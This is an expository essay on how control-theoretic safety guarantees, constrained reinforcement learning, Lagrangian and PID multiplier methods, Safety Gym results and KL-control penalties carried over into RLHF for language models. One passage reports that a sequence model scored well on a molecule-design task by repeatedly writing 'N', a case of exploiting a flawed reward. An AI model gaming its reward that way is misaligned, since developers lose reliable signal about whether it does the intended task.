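# How control-theoretic safety ideas moved into language model alignment, and what was lost

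## What a safety guarantee means in control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and robots. In the branch that deals with safety, an engineer lists the situations a machine must never get into and tries to prove that a particular way of operating it avoids them. Engineers developed the tools for these proofs to use on physical machines. Since about 2019, researchers have used several of them in work on aligning large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Aligning a model means trying to make it behave as its developers and users intend. Control theory is different from "AI control", the name for safeguards against AI models that may be untrustworthy.

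How much of a control-theoretic safety proof still holds for language models depends on what the proof originally established. The example of a car heading for a wall is enough to show this.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is 60 m from a wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The *state* is everything relevant about the present situation, here the distance and the speed. The *input* is what the controller, a driver or an onboard computer, can change from moment to moment, here the acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. In this case, the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration. A *disturbance* is any influence on the state that the controller does not choose, such as a wet patch or a tailwind. A *policy* is a rule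 that assigns an input to each state, such as "brake fully whenever the wall is closer than 50 m" or "never brake".

The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur. For the car, these are the states where its distance to the wall is below zero, so stopping with the bumper just touching the wall is not a failure. Braking fully from speed v takes v²/(2×5) metres, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The car therefore has 20 m to spare and can hold its present speed for one more second before it must brake fully.

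If the same car is 30 m from the wall at the same speed, it has not crashed, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even under full braking, and no policy does better. The states in which the car has not crashed therefore include some from which it can no longer avoid a crash, and most of the theory exists because of this difference. In their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) call the states outside the failure set the constraint set, and warn that a state in the constraint set is not necessarily safe. Their example is a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

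A *safe set* is a set of non-failure states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set forever. For the car, the largest safe set contains every state in which the distance is at least v²/10.

Checking the boundary of a set is enough to show that the state can stay inside it for ever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, state that a closed set has this property exactly when, at every point on its boundary, some available input makes the state move along the boundary or inwards. The result goes back to a theorem of Nagumo. On the car's boundary, the distance equals v²/10. Under full braking, the distance falls at rate v, and v²/10 falls at rate 2v×5/10, which is also v. The two sides stay equal, so the car's state moves along the boundary of the safe set until the car stops.

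Control theorists call a set *control invariant* if some policy can keep the system in it, and *forward invariant* under a given policy if that policy keeps it there. The car's safe set is control invariant, but it is not forward invariant under a driver who never brakes. A proof of safety therefore always applies to a system together with its controller.

Finding some safe set is usually easy: a parked car won't drive into a wall. Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot that stays safe by never moving will be sent back to the shop, and they recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not find a provably safe merge. It is harder to find a safe set large enough for the machine to do its job. The ideal is the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which at least one policy could avoid failure.

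### Five premises

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, point out that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the statement of the problem. The calculation for the car used five:

1. The controller can measure the state.
2. The designer knows the dynamics, or knows a bound on the error in the model of them.
3. The designer can write the failure set in terms of the state.
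4. The inputs have enough authority over the system to keep it out of failure.
5. Disturbances stay within a known bound.

Suppose the speedometer reads 20 m/s when the true speed is 25 m/s. The stopping distance is then 62.5 m and the car can no longer stop in time, though the controller computes a margin of 20 m. Hsu and colleagues say that assuming perfect knowledge of the state is always a simplification, though often an acceptable one. When it isn't acceptable, the controller must account for all the states that fit its measurements so far, or for a probability distribution over them, which makes the mathematics much harder.

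Errors in the dynamics have the same effect. With worn brakes that deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states that when the real system departs significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Designers usually handle this by replacing the single number with a range. If the designer knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², a worst-case proof uses 4, the stopping distance becomes 50 m, and the car at 60 m is still safe with half its former margin. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) combines model error and outside influences into one disturbance term in this way, which is why the second and fifth premises tend to hold or fail together. However, a model can allow for so much that nobody can prove anything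 useful with it. Hsu and colleagues mention one that is never wrong because it allows any next state.

The third premise is easy to overlook because physical examples meet it so easily. Wang and colleagues use a small vehicle on a race track, whose state consists of two numbers for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. Failure means leaving the track, moving at a speed outside 0.1 to 1.5 m/s, or turning too fast. Every danger the designer wants to rule out must be expressed as a condition on those five numbers. They don't include the position of a child who runs onto the track, so a theorem about them can't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid the child.

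The same vehicle also has limited control authority. It can speed up or slow down at no more than 1 m/s², and because it has a minimum speed, it cannot stop to avoid danger. It has to keep getting round the bends, and the less authority it has, the smaller the set of states from which it can do so.

A safety guarantee means that a system will avoid a specified class of failures under stated conditions. People sometimes call such guarantees naive because they take them as promises of absolute safety, which Hsu and colleagues consider a misreading. Engineers of self-driving cars write these conditions down as an *operational design domain*, which may exclude certain roads, weather or times of day. If the car leaves that domain, the theorem behind the guarantee is still true but no longer applies to the car.

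### From "always" to "on average"

The claim "the system avoids failure" needs a quantifier, so two proofs with the same premises can reach different conclusions. Four quantifiers are in common use, listed here from strongest to weakest, where F is the failure set and xₖ is the state at step k.

| Quantifier | Statement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | xₖ is outside F at every step, for every disturbance within the bound | Failure only if a premise is false |
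| Almost surely | P(xₖ is outside F at every step) = 1 | Failure on sequences of events with total probability zero |
| With probability at least 1−δ | P(xₖ is outside F at every step) ≥ 1−δ | Failure in a share δ of runs, even with every premise true |
| On average | Expected total cost ≤ a fixed limit | Heavy damage in some runs, if the rest incur little |

"Always" and "almost surely" are similar guarantees. An "always" guarantee needs only a bound on the disturbances, while "almost surely" needs a probability distribution over them and ignores sequences with probability zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever.

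The third is much weaker. Hsu and colleagues think it suits a robot vacuum cleaner, which may knock something over now and then, but not a self-driving car, because the rare events that a small δ leaves out are often the dangerous ones. The size of δ also matters a great deal. In commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues report, designers must deal with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

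A probabilistic guarantee can cover the whole run or only a single step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay in the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1−δ. The probabilistic level in Brunke and colleagues' scheme applies to each step separately. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, a thousand-step run is safe throughout only about 37% of the time.

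A guarantee that holds on average is weaker than one that holds on every run. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer assigns a cost to bad states or actions and requires the expected total over a run to stay within a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy problem that shows the difference. At each step an agent goes left, which brings a reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. Suppose the limit is three units. If the limit must hold almost surely, the best policy goes left three times and then right, so it has to keep count. If the limit applies only to the average, a policy with no memory can go left with probability 3/4 at every step. Its expected damage is exactly three units, but 32% of its runs exceed three.

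Limiting an average can sometimes also limit a probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the standard inequality that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Keeping that expected number at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of entering an unsafe state at or below 1%. This works only when the constrained average counts visits to unsafe states and its limit is well below one. With a limit of five visits, the inequality shows only that the probability is at most five, which is true of any probability.

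The plain penalty ranks below all four. The designer subtracts something from the objective whenever the system misbehaves, in the hope that optimisation will reduce the misbehaviour. Brunke and colleagues put penalties and average limits together in their lowest level, where safety is encouraged, though an average limit at least sets a number that somebody can check.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they take effect. Wachi and colleagues distinguish methods that keep a system safe during learning from those that guarantee safety only after learning has converged. The second kind may come too late for a robot that can break itself or injure a bystander during training.

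### A language model as a policy

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Text generation fits the vocabulary of control fairly naturally. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes it as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action, which control theorists call the input, is the next token. The dynamics append that token to the text. This step is deterministic, so all the randomness is in the choice of token, which is made by the language model acting as the policy. A special token ends the run.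 *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds the developer's standing instructions to the state and a maximum length as a second way for the run to end.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) widens the boundary of the system to include the user and the outside world, so an action may be a whole sentence, and its effects come through what a person does next. In one example, a child asks a chatbot how to prepare food. Advice to take a bowl harms nobody at that moment, but if the bowl is metal and the next step involves a microwave, the situation resembles that of the car at 30 m. In the paper's framing, the chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

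### Reward models and human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. It can then continue any document, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or to decline dangerous requests. The best-known method for giving it these tendencies is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

In the basic version, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each response a score that accounts for these choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1+e^−(r(A)−r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read.

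The third stage is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. When this is modeled as a decision process, every token receives zero reward except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. Training recipes vary, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that published results are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings.

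This procedure maximises an expected score over prompts and responses, with no failure set and no limit. If one response in a thousand is terrible and scores ten points below the rest, the average falls by only 0.01, and a slight improvement in the other 999 makes up for it. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish human values, which correspond to the objective a system optimises, from critical human needs, which correspond to constraints it must always satisfy. A single reward score merges the two. In its discussion of soft constraints, the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls rewards from human feedback error-prone for safety, because people find it hard to use the signal that measures performance to also convey a constraint that is conditional or rarely applies.

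### Training and generation

Engineers of physical machines can build safety into the policy itself, or leave the policy alone and place a *safety filter* between it and the machine. The filter passes the policy's actions through unless they would lead to failure, in which case it substitutes others. For the car, a filter would let the driver do anything until the distance fell to v²/10 and then apply the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers did not need a model of the pilot, because a filter of this kind works with any primary controller. That is much of its appeal when the controller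 is a neural network that nobody can verify.

Developers can apply safety ideas to language models at the same two points. During training, they can add a penalty or a constraint to the RLHF objective, which changes the weights, and the finished model then runs without an external check. They can also intervene during generation, with the weights fixed. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) presents one of many methods that do this while the model writes. Other software checks the prompt before it reaches the model or the response before it reaches the user, and blocks whatever a classifier flags.

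A safety filter must not only block unsafe actions but also supply a safe action in place of each one it rejects. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) observes that current guardrails for language models mostly only refuse. Refusal is usually harmless when the model is writing an essay, but it can cause a crash when the model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed.

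## Constrained decision processes and Lagrange multipliers before language models

The weakest of the four guarantees is a limit on average cost. Researchers learned to impose this limit on neural networks with thousands of parameters, which made it a natural candidate for language models. The mathematics behind it, the constrained Markov decision process (*constrained MDP*), was already well developed in the 1990s.

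### The problem and its exact solution

A constrained MDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the designer supplies a reward r(s,a) and a cost c(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a limit d, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward or cost that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. A policy π then has two expected totals:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ]

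The problem is to make J(π) as large as possible while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two routes and its rewards are not discounted. The short route earns 10 points per trip but takes the robot past people for 40 seconds. The long route earns 6 points and takes it past people for 10 seconds. The time spent passing people must average no more than 25 seconds per trip. Always taking the long route meets this limit and earns 6 points per trip. Choosing the route by a fair coin toss before each trip raises the average reward to 8 points and still meets the limit, with an average of exactly 25 seconds.

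*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) shows how to solve such problems exactly when there are few states and the designer knows every transition probability. The method uses the *occupation measure* ρ(s,a), the share of discounted time that the system spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and the dynamics add only linear constraints, which require the system to be in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total share of state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in that state.

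Some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to choose between actions at random. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions, counted across all states, than a policy that never randomises. The robot has one constraint, so it needs to randomise in only one state, between two actions.

The guarantee applies to the run as seen from its start. In ordinary decision processes, optimal policies obey Bellman's principle, meaning that the rest of the policy is still optimal from whatever state it has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that under limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle. A policy may therefore be optimal on average over all possible runs and still be a poor choice in the state a particular run has reached.

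Linear programming also needs a separate unknown for every pair of state and action. A simulated humanoid whose state consists of 102 numbers would have 10¹⁰² states even if each number could take only ten values.

### A price on cost

For larger problems, researchers turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* subtracts from the reward a charge for every unit of cost above the limit:

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

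The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. When λ is fixed, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any existing algorithm works. For the warehouse robot, the short route is worth 10 − 40λ and the long one 6 − 10λ, so the short route is better until λ reaches about 0.133, after which the long one is.

The penalty coefficient is difficult to choose by hand. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a coefficient of 1, the robot heavily violated the safety constraint, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

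The alternative is to adjust the price during training. Any price gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward, as a feasible policy never pays a positive charge. The designer wants the lowest such bound, and so moves λ in the direction that reduces L. Since L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), a step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit))

With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and η = 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. If the cost falls below 25, the multiplier decreases, but never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the policy for causing harm. Safe RLHF applied the same idea to a language model in 2023.

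The robot example shows what can go wrong. When the multiplier is zero, the robot takes the short route and incurs a cost of 40, so the multiplier rises to 0.15. That is above 0.133, so the robot switches to the long route. Its cost drops to 10, the multiplier falls by 0.15 to zero, and the robot switches back. The routes alternate forever, with an average cost of exactly 25 and an average reward of 8, the best possible, but the robot does not have the optimal policy at any stage.

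### The zero duality gap

Let P* be the highest reward of any feasible policy, and D* the lowest upper bound on that reward that any multiplier gives. The difference D* − P* is the *duality gap*. At the critical multiplier, both of the robot's routes are worth about 10 − 0.133 × 15 = 8. The coin toss also earns 8, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not randomise, it would earn at most 6, and the gap would be 2.

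Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). This holds even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and nonconvex problems usually have a gap.

The proof relies on occupation measures, which describe how much time a policy spends in each state and action. For any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures, there is a policy whose occupation measure equals that average. Its reward and costs are the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough to make the duality gap zero. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already established a no-gap result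 for linear programs over countable state spaces. Paternain and colleagues worked with continuous states and actions and extended the analysis to neural networks.

That extension gives only an approximate result. Suppose a network can imitate any policy so closely that its action probabilities at every state differ by at most ε in total. The value found using multipliers then falls short of P* by at most a constant times ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the imitation error is multiplied by a hundred, and the constant grows with the size of the multipliers. The proof that the multiplier updates converge also assumes a reinforcement learning algorithm that comes within a fixed distance of the true maximum for every choice of multipliers. Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in use mostly don't meet the first assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a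 distribution over actions.

The experiment used a small grid with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one. The duality gap effectively disappeared when an exact shortest-path algorithm performed the maximisation. It shrank more slowly with only one learning step per multiplier update, and a policy that grouped too many squares together could not learn the task.

The result also depends on knowing the dynamics. A designer may know the transition probabilities only within a range and want the limit to hold in the worst case, as with the car whose brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s². *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a problem with a positive duality gap. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

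### Why the final policy may still break the limit

A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It does not guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy the constraint, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains. The optimal policy always maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may tie with it. At the warehouse robot's critical multiplier, always taking the short route scores 8, the same as the coin toss, but exceeds the limit by 15 seconds on every trip.

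In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring posts and as much of the rest as possible at a base, which it has to leave after every visit. Under the optimal policy, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability and spends a third of its time in each place. If both multipliers are below 1, returning to base whenever possible maximises the Lagrangian. If either is above 1, staying forever at the post with the higher multiplier maximises it. If both equal 1, every policy gives the same value, including one that never visits the second post.

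The policies from training approach the constrained optimum only if no other policy ties with it in maximising the Lagrangian. Such ties should be common, because constrained problems often require a randomised policy. With the multiplier fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary decision problem, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. If the constrained optimum has to randomise, at least one other policy must therefore tie with it.

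Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multiplier keeps updating while the agent acts, the resulting sequence of policies satisfies each constraint on average over time, with probability one, as the length of the run goes to infinity. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and the existence of a policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin. In their simulation of the three locations, the agent did not spend the required share of time at the first location in any single ten-step round, but its average over all rounds met the requirement.

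A designer can use this result by training a policy that takes the current multiplier as an extra input, then continuing to update the multiplier after training. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on its constraints. The designer could also keep every policy from training and draw one at random, but storing them all is impractical for large networks, and averaging their weights does not average their behaviour. If the designer instead stops training and deploys only the last set of weights, the theorem gives no guarantee about those weights.

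*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) continues research on carrying the constraint's history in the state. It tracks the cumulative constraint directly and adds a bounded adjustment to the reward, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and constraint violation.

### A bound on every update

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee that every policy would come close to meeting the limit during training as well as at the end. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes the multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the old one.

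The difficulty is to predict the cost of a policy that nobody has run yet. CPO estimates it from the states that the current policy visits, which works as long as the new policy behaves similarly. The algorithm therefore permits only updates inside a *trust region*, where the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is at most δ. If the update is solved exactly, the new policy satisfies

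J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one.

The denominator makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's discounted total can exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would satisfy the limit at every step, but set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice.

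The version they ran makes further compromises, and the bound does not directly apply to any of them. It replaces the objective and the cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, estimates all three from sampled runs, and solves the resulting equations approximately. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraint. If the approximate problem has no solution, a recovery step ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. As a safety margin, most of the experiments constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

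The approximations seemed harmless in the 2017 experiments. CPO kept simulated point, ant and humanoid robots close to their constraint limits, while the ordinary multiplier update repeatedly over-corrected and under-corrected before settling.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a harder test, reversed that verdict. It is a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring progress on agents that respect safety constraints during training. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, shares an author with CPO. Alex Ray later co-wrote the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human feedback.

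Safety Gym has three robots: a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo". Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. Depending on the task, it must stay out of hazard zones and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter combine into 18 constrained environments, and the layout changes at random in every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's total cost, and the experiments set a limit of 25 on the average total over episodes of 1,000 steps.

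The comparison covered two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier, as well as CPO. The figures are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. Violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training, and cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
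|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple multiplier methods came close to the limit. CPO earned more reward, but its constraint violation was still well over half of PPO's, which Ray and colleagues attribute to CPO's approximation errors. They note that this contradicts the 2017 result. The evidence is weakened by having three random seeds per environment, hand-tuned settings, and a version of CPO without the inflated cost that had given it a margin. Still, CPO's violation was about twenty or more times that of the multiplier methods, and one of CPO's inventors coauthored the study.

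The multiplier methods earned far less reward than unconstrained PPO. On the Doggo robot, they met the limit but earned only 0% and 5% as much, even though unconstrained algorithms could make the same robot walk.

Ray and colleagues also answer the objection, more important for text than for robots, that a designer who can't write a correct reward may be no better at writing a correct cost, in which case constraints only move the problem. They reply that developers can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, and conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against hitting people is useful whatever a robot is building. The applications they had in mind included question-answering systems that should not give misleading answers about medical emergencies.

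### The multiplier as a controller

With multiplier methods, the cost still swung above and below the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between the cost and the limit. A controller that responds to accumulated error is an *integral* controller, and a poorly tuned one oscillates. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to 25. λ then takes time to fall, running a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, and meanwhile pushes the cost well below the limit.

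The usual remedy in industry is a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* term for the present error and a *derivative* term for its rate of change:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

Suppose the accumulated excess is 300, K_I is 0.01, and the cost has just dropped from 30 to 20 against a limit of 25. The integral term alone lowers the multiplier from 3.00 to 2.95. A proportional term with K_P = 0.1 immediately subtracts another 0.5. If the cost had instead risen from 10 to 20, a derivative term with K_D = 0.1 would have added 1.0 while the policy was still within its limit. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so it never slows them.

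Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments under the plain multiplier update. The proportional term damped the oscillation, and the derivative term removed the overshoot in an environment where the Doggo robot had to press buttons. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots collected less reward. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

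Its measurements also show that the worst episodes can have costs far above the average. On a car navigation task during training, TRPO with a multiplier had an average cost of about 17 per episode, but a tenth of the episodes had costs of 51 or more. With PID, the average was about 14, and one episode in a hundred had a cost of at least 83.

### What the methods could promise by the end of 2021

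All of these guarantees apply to a cost function that the designer has already written or learned, and none of them limits the cost of an individual run.

1. **For a small, fully known model,** linear programming finds the policy with the highest expected reward among all those whose expected cost, counted from the start, is within the limit.
2. **If rewards are bounded and some policy has room to spare,** the best price gives exactly the best feasible reward. For a network that can imitate any policy to within ε, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε/(1−γ).
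3. **If the learning algorithm also comes within δ of the maximum at every price,** a finite number of price updates brings the value close to that optimum. The last policy may still break the limit.
4. **If the multiplier keeps updating during operation and its measurements are unbiased,** the time average meets the limit with probability one over an endless run. Any finite stretch may exceed it.
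5. **After an exactly solved CPO update,** expected cost is at most the limit plus √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)².
6. **For the approximate algorithms that people actually ran on neural networks,** there was no theorem about the finished policy, only a record of average costs near the limit on simulated robots.

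## The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point

In RLHF, developers seldom maximise the reward score alone. They also subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, ρ the starting model and π the model in training. The logarithm, averaged over the responses that π writes, is the KL divergence KL(π‖ρ), measured in *nats*. If every response π gives is twice as likely as it was under ρ, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The weight β is the amount subtracted from the average reward for each nat of divergence.

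This *KL penalty* comes from stochastic optimal control, the part of control theory that deals with random systems. It reached language models through earlier work on a program that wrote melodies.

### KL control

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* lets the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly, instead of picking an action from a list as in an ordinary decision process. The system has *passive dynamics* p(x′|x), the random behaviour it follows when the controller does not intervene. The controller may replace these probabilities with others, u(x′|x), but it incurs a penalty of q(x) for being in state x plus KL(u‖p) for changing the probabilities.

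*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates this with a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Rigging it to land tails every time costs 0.69 in divergence. Biasing it so that heads comes up 27% of the time gives the lowest total cost, 0.38. In general, the best probability of a next state is proportional to its passive probability times e^(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from that state onwards.

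Todorov used the KL term because it made the problem faster to solve, not as a safety measure. With it, the equation for v, which normally contains a minimisation over actions, becomes linear in e^(−v). This let him approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than with dynamic programming. The term also has a physical meaning, since it equals the usual quadratic energy penalty for a continuous system with Gaussian noise.

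The formulation did require u to be zero wherever p is zero, an absolute prohibition that prevents a controller from making a physically impossible transition. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so this prohibition rules out no text.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost of a whole trajectory as a single KL divergence. The best distribution over trajectories is then the passive one times e^(−total cost), rescaled to sum to one. With a response in place of the trajectory and r/β in place of the negative cost, the same formula gives the ideal policy for RLHF:

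π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.1, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was in the starting model.

### From melodies to GPT-2

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. The melodies it generated were dull, and 63% of their notes were in excessively repeated passages. The researchers then rewarded the network for following rules of melody, such as staying in key, and penalized it for departing from the original network, which served as the passive dynamics. Repetition almost vanished, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone produced notes that were about as probable under the original network as random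 notes.

The paper describes KL control as a branch of stochastic optimal control and cites Todorov and Kappen. It also contains an early sign that the penalty does not prevent a model from exploiting a flawed reward. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, the network could score well by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or by writing long chains of carbon, so the researchers had to add penalties against both by hand.

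*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), with Jaques again as first author, applied KL control to chatbots. Later that year, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty to train the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They credit the penalty to the two Jaques papers and cite neither Todorov nor Kappen, so readers can find the connection to control theory only by following the citations back another step. Some later authors restored the connection. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), for example, cites Kappen's paper alongside *Sequence Tutor*.

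The penalty's purpose changed when it moved to language models. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the output varied, keep the model in the range where the reward model's scores were valid, and keep the text coherent, since their labellers judged only its style. Without the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

The fast exact solution from control theory did not carry over to language models, because computing Z(x) for a 24-token continuation with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens means summing over about 10¹¹³ texts. Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. On a test task where they could estimate the optimum by sampling, their policy fell significantly short of it after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

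### A controller for the price

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β move:

eₜ = clip( (KL(πₜ,ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ (1 + K_β eₜ), with K_β = 0.1

The clip function limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the raw error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the maximum per update. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description, 10 for positive sentiment and 8 for tests on a smaller model. For summaries, β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

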